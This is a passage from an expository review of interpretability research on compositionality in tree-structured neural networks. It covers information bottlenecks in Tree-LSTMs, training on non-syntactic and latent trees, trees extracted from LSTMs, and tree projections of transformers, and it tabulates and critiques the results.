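The node for (0 + 3) can't compute the correct value, because that value depends on a number in the other half of the tree. It has to pass upwards the information that it contains a zero, while the left half has to pass upwards both the 4 and the sum, 6. The networks learned to do this, and their predictions for the exceptions came close to the correct values. Dankers and Titov conclude that a Tree-LSTM can follow the hierarchy of the tree without being locally compositional, by carrying information about individual leaves up the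 tree.

The nodes need not have stored whole expressions, because three numbers per phrase would be enough: its normal value, its first number, and how many zeros it adds minus how many it subtracts. At the root of the example, these give 6 − (3 + 1 × 4) = −1. A probe for the normal value could then succeed at every node without revealing the other two numbers.

### Limiting what a node can pass up

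Dankers and Titov then added a bottleneck, which limits how much information each node can pass to its parent. Two of their three versions are simple. One uses shorter vectors, and another uses dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training. The third, the deep variational information bottleneck, adds noise to what each inner node passes up:

```
z = μ(x) + σ(x) ⊙ ε
```

Here x is the node vector, μ and σ are outputs of two learned linear layers, and ε is random noise. The memory cell has a separate bottleneck of the same kind. Training minimises the average of

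```
β × KL( p(z|x), r(z) )   −   log q(y|z)
   information loss           task loss
```

The task loss is low when the network can predict the correct answer y from z. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of z for this phrase differs from r, a distribution shared by all phrases. If the two are identical, z contains no information about the phrase. The weight β sets how strongly training penalises information in z.

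If r is a standard normal distribution, the penalty for one entry of z is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero for an entry of pure noise, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and about 2.3 for an entry that transmits the value 1 with a noise level of 0.1. Passing 8 up the tree therefore incurs a smaller penalty than passing up 5 and 3 separately.

As expected, increasing β harmed performance on the exceptions much more than on the ordinary expressions. Early in training, all the networks treated every "0" as an ordinary zero. Only those with a low β later learned the exceptions. Shorter vectors and dropout had similar effects.

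But the exceptions were also rare, and a network with limited capacity may fail on rare patterns first, whether or not they are local. One could distinguish between these explanations by adding a multiplication sign to 12% of the expressions. Multiplication would be just as rare, but each node could compute it from its children's values.

### Ranking sentences by compositionality

Dankers and Titov also use the bottleneck to score each expression. They measure the distance between the expression's vector in a network with the bottleneck and its vector in a network without one. A large distance suggests that representing the expression requires information that the bottleneck removes.

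Two networks can arrange the same information differently, so their vectors must be aligned before they are compared. One method is to train the bottleneck network to reproduce the other network's vectors and measure the distance that remains between them. The other is to train both networks separately and apply canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions along which the two sets of vectors correlate most strongly. On the arithmetic task, the resulting rankings separated the exceptions from the ordinary expressions across a range of bottleneck strengths.

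Sentiment has no correct ranking to compare with, so Dankers and Titov trained another network on the five-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, giving it each word's sentiment instead of the word itself. Such a network can hardly learn that "drop dead gorgeous" is positive. Stronger bottlenecks made the ordinary networks' predictions more similar to this network's, until the bottlenecks were so strong that the ordinary networks stopped working properly.

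Sentences whose sentiment lay between that of the root's two children tended to rank near the compositional end. Sentences that reversed their children's sentiment, or that contained idioms or sarcasm, tended to rank towards the other end. This fits the intended interpretation, but Dankers and Titov chose the bottleneck settings after comparing validation rankings with those from the sentiment-only network, which may have favoured this result.

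They also used the ranking to divide the treebank into new training and test sets, keeping the sentence lengths and classes similar. The table shows the accuracy of an LSTM and of RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer:

| Sentences in the test set | LSTM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Most compositional | 50.5% | 54.6% |
| Least compositional | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Random | 47.8% | 56.5% |

The least compositional sentences were harder for both models, especially the LSTM. But RoBERTa did best on the random test set, so compositional sentences were not simply easier for it. Each division also changes the training set, which contains few sentences like those in the test set unless the division is random.

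The rankings correlated, at up to 0.46, with a measure of how much a model has to memorise a sentence to classify it correctly. Dankers and Titov expected this because idioms have to be memorised, but it also fits the explanation that bottlenecks mainly harm rare patterns. The ranking is still useful for choosing which coloured trees to draw, because a sample from both ends would include sentences that phrase-by-phrase composition describes poorly.

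Dankers and Titov point out that the ranking depends on the trees. A sentence that seems non-compositional with one tree may be more compositional with a better one.

### Training on trees without syntax

Training the same network on trees that ignore grammar can test whether the parser's tree matters. Shi and colleagues did this for ten tasks, averaging five runs for each result. They used the same balanced, left-branching and right-branching trees as in their saliency maps.

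They trained every version with and without a leaf network, here a bidirectional LSTM that processes the whole sentence and supplies the leaf vectors. The table shows results for four of the tasks, first without the leaf network and then with it. Relation and entailment are scored by accuracy in per cent, and translation and reconstruction by BLEU, which measures overlap with the correct text.

| Trees | Relation between two nouns | Entailment | Translation | Reconstructing the sentence |
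|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 66.6 / 68.6 | 81.3 / 82.8 | 19.1 / 22.2 | 44.3 / 72.9 |
| Balanced | 66.2 / 69.6 | 81.1 / 82.6 | 19.0 / 22.3 | 49.4 / 76.0 |
| Left-branching | 67.8 / 67.7 | 81.3 / 82.8 | 19.2 / 21.6 | 48.0 / 72.9 |
| Right-branching | 68.6 / 68.7 | 81.0 / 82.8 | 19.7 / 23.1 | 54.7 / 80.4 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that syntax may not be the main reason tree networks do well. They suggest that right-branching trees help with translation and reconstruction because the first words are close to the root, and the network has to produce those words first.

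Balanced trees seem to benefit from being shallow. To test this, Shi and colleagues generated random trees by splitting each group of words in half with probability ρ and otherwise separating a single word from the rest. A ρ of 0 gives left-branching trees and a ρ of 1 gives balanced ones. On the three tasks, results generally improved as ρ increased and the trees became shallower.

Balanced trees did better than parser trees on seven of the ten tasks with the leaf network, but parser trees did better on seven without it, though never by more than 0.4 points. The parser's groupings may therefore help a little when the tree is the only way to combine words, but this advantage disappears when the leaves already contain information about the rest of the sentence.

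Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, found a similar pattern with random trees. Their networks judged whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows accuracy on MultiNLI, a collection of such sentence pairs from varied sources:

| Trees | With a leaf network | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | 68.2% | 67.6% |
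| Balanced | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Random | 68.0% | 66.2% |

Replacing the parser's trees with random ones lowered the score by only 0.2 points with a leaf network, but by 1.4 points without one. Each figure is from the best of five runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. An ordinary LSTM, which uses no tree, reached 69.1%.

A leaf network adds outside context to each phrase's vector. Separately, it makes the groupings matter less, which weakens the case for building a visualisation around the tree.

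These studies retrained the network for each kind of tree, so they show that a network can learn to work with different groupings, not that a network trained on parse trees ignores them. Explaining a particular network requires keeping its weights fixed and changing only the tree. A balanced tree would be a poor replacement because the network wasn't trained on such groupings, so a worse result would be hard to interpret. The parser's second-best tree would be a fairer test. If the prediction rarely changes even when the two trees group important words differently, the drawn tree is not essential to the result.

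### Trees that the network chooses

A latent tree is one that the model builds instead of receiving from a parser. Williams and colleagues studied two networks that learn to build such trees from the entailment task alone. ST-Gumbel scores every pair of neighbouring words or phrases, merges the best pair and repeats until one vector is left. RL-SPINN processes the sentence from left to right and learns when to merge through reinforcement learning.

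With a leaf network, ST-Gumbel reached 69.5% on MultiNLI, higher than any of the networks that used parser trees. It might have discovered a better grammar than the parser's. If so, separate runs should find similar trees. Williams and colleagues trained each network five times, with different random seeds and settings, and compared the groupings using F1, which is 100 for identical trees:

| Network | Agreement between runs | Agreement with the parser | Average word depth |
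|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN, trained to imitate the parser | 71.5 | 70.2 | 6.2 |
| ST-Gumbel | 49.9 | 23.7 | 4.1 |
| RL-SPINN | 92.7 | 18.8 | 8.6 |
| Random trees | 32.6 | 27.0 | 4.4 |

RL-SPINN's runs agree well with each other, but only because the model learned to produce almost entirely left-branching trees. This makes it close to an ordinary sequence model, and the high agreement isn't evidence that it learned a grammar.

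ST-Gumbel's trees are more varied, but they match the parser's slightly less well than random trees do. The network combined the first two words of the sentence in 77.4% of cases. It also combined a negation word with the next word about 67% of the time. This works for "not good", but it splits "not at all" into "not at" and "all". Other groupings included "discussed the", which has no clear meaning on its own.

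A drawing of a latent tree accurately shows the order in which the network combined its vectors. It doesn't show that the sentence has this structure, or that the network needs this tree to get the right answer, since another run may do equally well with a different one. Drawing the trees from several runs side by side would show which groupings recur. Comparing these trees with balanced and left-branching ones is also important, because a general preference for shallow or one-sided trees can make the runs agree even when the words don't affect the tree.

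### Evidence in favour of syntactic trees

Kim and colleagues argue that grammatical knowledge is still useful. With parser trees and grammatical categories, their Tree-LSTM scored higher than the original version of ST-Gumbel on three tests:

| Test | Kim and colleagues | ST-Gumbel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 54.4% | 53.7% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 85.9% | 85.6% |

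The differences are small, and Kim and colleagues report the best of several runs for their sentiment results. When they compared versions of their own model on two-class sentiment, adding simple vectors for categories such as noun phrase did not change test accuracy. Accuracy improved only when a second Tree-LSTM computed each phrase's category vector from the categories below it, so that the vector reflected the phrase's internal structure.

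This is better evidence that syntactic information can help, because the rest of the model stayed the same. But all versions used the parser's trees, so the comparison doesn't show whether those trees work better than balanced ones. On the much larger entailment dataset, the categories seemed to have less effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network may learn some syntactic rules for itself given enough text.

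Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher report larger gains in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*. Averaged over seven tests of linguistic information, their tree-based sentence vectors reached 80.9% to 81.9% accuracy, compared with 64.5% to 76.2% for simple averages of the same word vectors. However, some of the tests measure information about the parse tree. On one, which involves predicting the sequence of phrase categories just below the root, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 87.6% with GloVe word vectors. Because the model receives the tree as input and is trained to predict phrase categories, this result shows that it preserves syntactic information, but not that it needs the tree to understand the sentence. Training the same model on balanced trees would help to test whether it does.

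### Dependence on the parser

If a network relies on its tree, parsing errors can affect both its output and the visualisation. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher blame bad parse trees for their model's poor results on two datasets containing garbled sentences. In one dataset, some sentences have two neighbouring words swapped, and in the other, some have a word replaced with an unsuitable one.

The researchers give no accuracy figures for these tests. The explanation is also uncertain, because the composition function was trained on Wikipedia sentences and might handle scrambled sentences badly even with sensible trees. The researchers plan to study the effect of parser quality systematically. They also cite Sachan and colleagues (2021), who found that hand-annotated trees gave significantly better results than trees from a parser. This is more direct evidence because it compares trees for the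 same sentences.

A similar check for a single picture is to parse the sentence with two parsers, run the network on both trees and compare the predictions. Where the trees differ, an odd colour may reflect a parsing error rather than a weakness in the composition function. If the network makes the same prediction with both trees, a caption should not attribute the result to a phrase that occurs in only one of them.

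### Trees extracted from an LSTM

Some methods extract a tree from a network that never received or built one. Zhang and Nie (2020), in *Inducing Grammar from Long Short-Term Memory Networks by Shapley Decomposition*, trained two LSTMs to classify sentences in the sentiment treebank as positive or negative. The LSTM with 50-dimensional vectors reached 82.2% accuracy, and the one with 500-dimensional vectors reached 85.3%. Zhang and Nie then built trees with a simplified version of agglomerative contextual decomposition, which groups words by their contribution to the output. The method is slow for long sentences, so they used only sentences with fewer than 20 words.

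The Jaccard index measures how similar two trees are by the percentage of all their distinct groupings that appear in both. Against the parser's trees, the extracted trees scored 29.7 and 30.2, while random trees scored 27.6. The extracted trees were more similar to left-branching trees, with scores of 36.9 and 33.7, which may reflect the order in which an LSTM processes words.

Zhang and Nie also trained recursive networks on the extracted trees. If the trees captured how the LSTMs composed sentiment, one might expect these networks to perform well. The table shows their accuracy at the root:

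| Source of the trees | Basic recursive network | Tree-LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 50-dimensional LSTM | 60.4% | 63.3% |
| 500-dimensional LSTM | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| Parser | 74.5% | 78.1% |

The trees from the more accurate LSTM gave the worse results, in one case barely better than guessing. Zhang and Nie conclude that the extracted trees are not equivalent to the LSTM's computation. The labels for the inner nodes, which they took from the LSTM's contribution scores, could also be part of the problem. Training on parser trees labelled by the same method would show how much of the gap comes from the groupings.

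### Tree projections of transformers

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, start from the fact that in any bottom-up tree computation, a phrase's vector depends only on its own words. They therefore look for phrases whose vectors change little when the surrounding words are hidden:

1. Run the transformer on the sentence and average the final vectors of the words in each possible phrase.
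2. Compute the phrase's vector again, but stop its words from attending to words outside the phrase. This restriction can begin at a chosen layer instead of the first.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors.
4. Choose the binary tree whose phrases have the smallest total distance. This is the tree projection.

Suppose that in "red apples fell" the distance is 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.4 for "apples fell". The method chooses ((red apples) fell). To measure how tree-like the transformer is, it subtracts the chosen tree's total from the average total over all possible trees. There are only two trees here, so the score is 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15. A transformer that ignored context would have a distance of 0 for both phrases, so neither tree would fit better than the other and the score would be 0.

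Murty and colleagues prove that the error of the best tree-structured approximation is at most the chosen tree's total distance. A sufficiently flexible recursive network could output exactly the vector each phrase has without context, and its error would then equal this total. But such a network might need a very complicated composition function, so a small distance shows that phrases keep similar vectors in different contexts but doesn't show that a simple rule combines them.

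They applied the method to eight transformer encoders during training on three datasets. The tasks were to translate sentences or questions into logical formulas, or to carry out nested operations on lists. Seven of the eight encoders became more tree-like. On two of the datasets, the projections of all encoders also moved closer to the correct parse trees. On two of the three datasets, an encoder's degree of tree-likeness was a better predictor of its accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts than its accuracy on ordinary test examples was.

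The projection doesn't require correct parse trees, but Murty and colleagues used them to choose the layer where the restriction on attention begins. They note that tuning this layer often improves the resulting trees significantly. Some of the match with syntax could therefore come from the tuning, although tuning alone would not easily explain why the match improves during training.

Murty and colleagues also trained encoders to predict hidden words, without any logical formulas. The projections of these encoders did not move closer to the correct trees, a finding Murty and colleagues limit to the small datasets they used. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) cite it as a reason to give a self-supervised network explicit parse trees, but leave out that limitation. The result is weak evidence about transformers trained on vast amounts of text.

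A close-fitting projection shows that a recursive network could approximate the transformer's phrase vectors on the sentences tested, but not that the transformer combines words in the tree's order. Murty and colleagues make this distinction by calling their account functional rather than topological, since the attention patterns need not look like a tree. The method also returns a tree for every sentence, however poor the fit, so a drawing of the tree should include its fit score.

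An intervention could test whether the transformer relies on the phrases in the projection. One would replace a phrase's vectors at a middle layer with vectors computed from the phrase alone, run the remaining layers normally and check whether the output changes. Repeating this for word groups of the same length that cross the tree's phrase boundaries would provide a baseline. If replacing the tree's phrases changes the output much less often than replacing these groups, the boundaries matter to the transformer's output.
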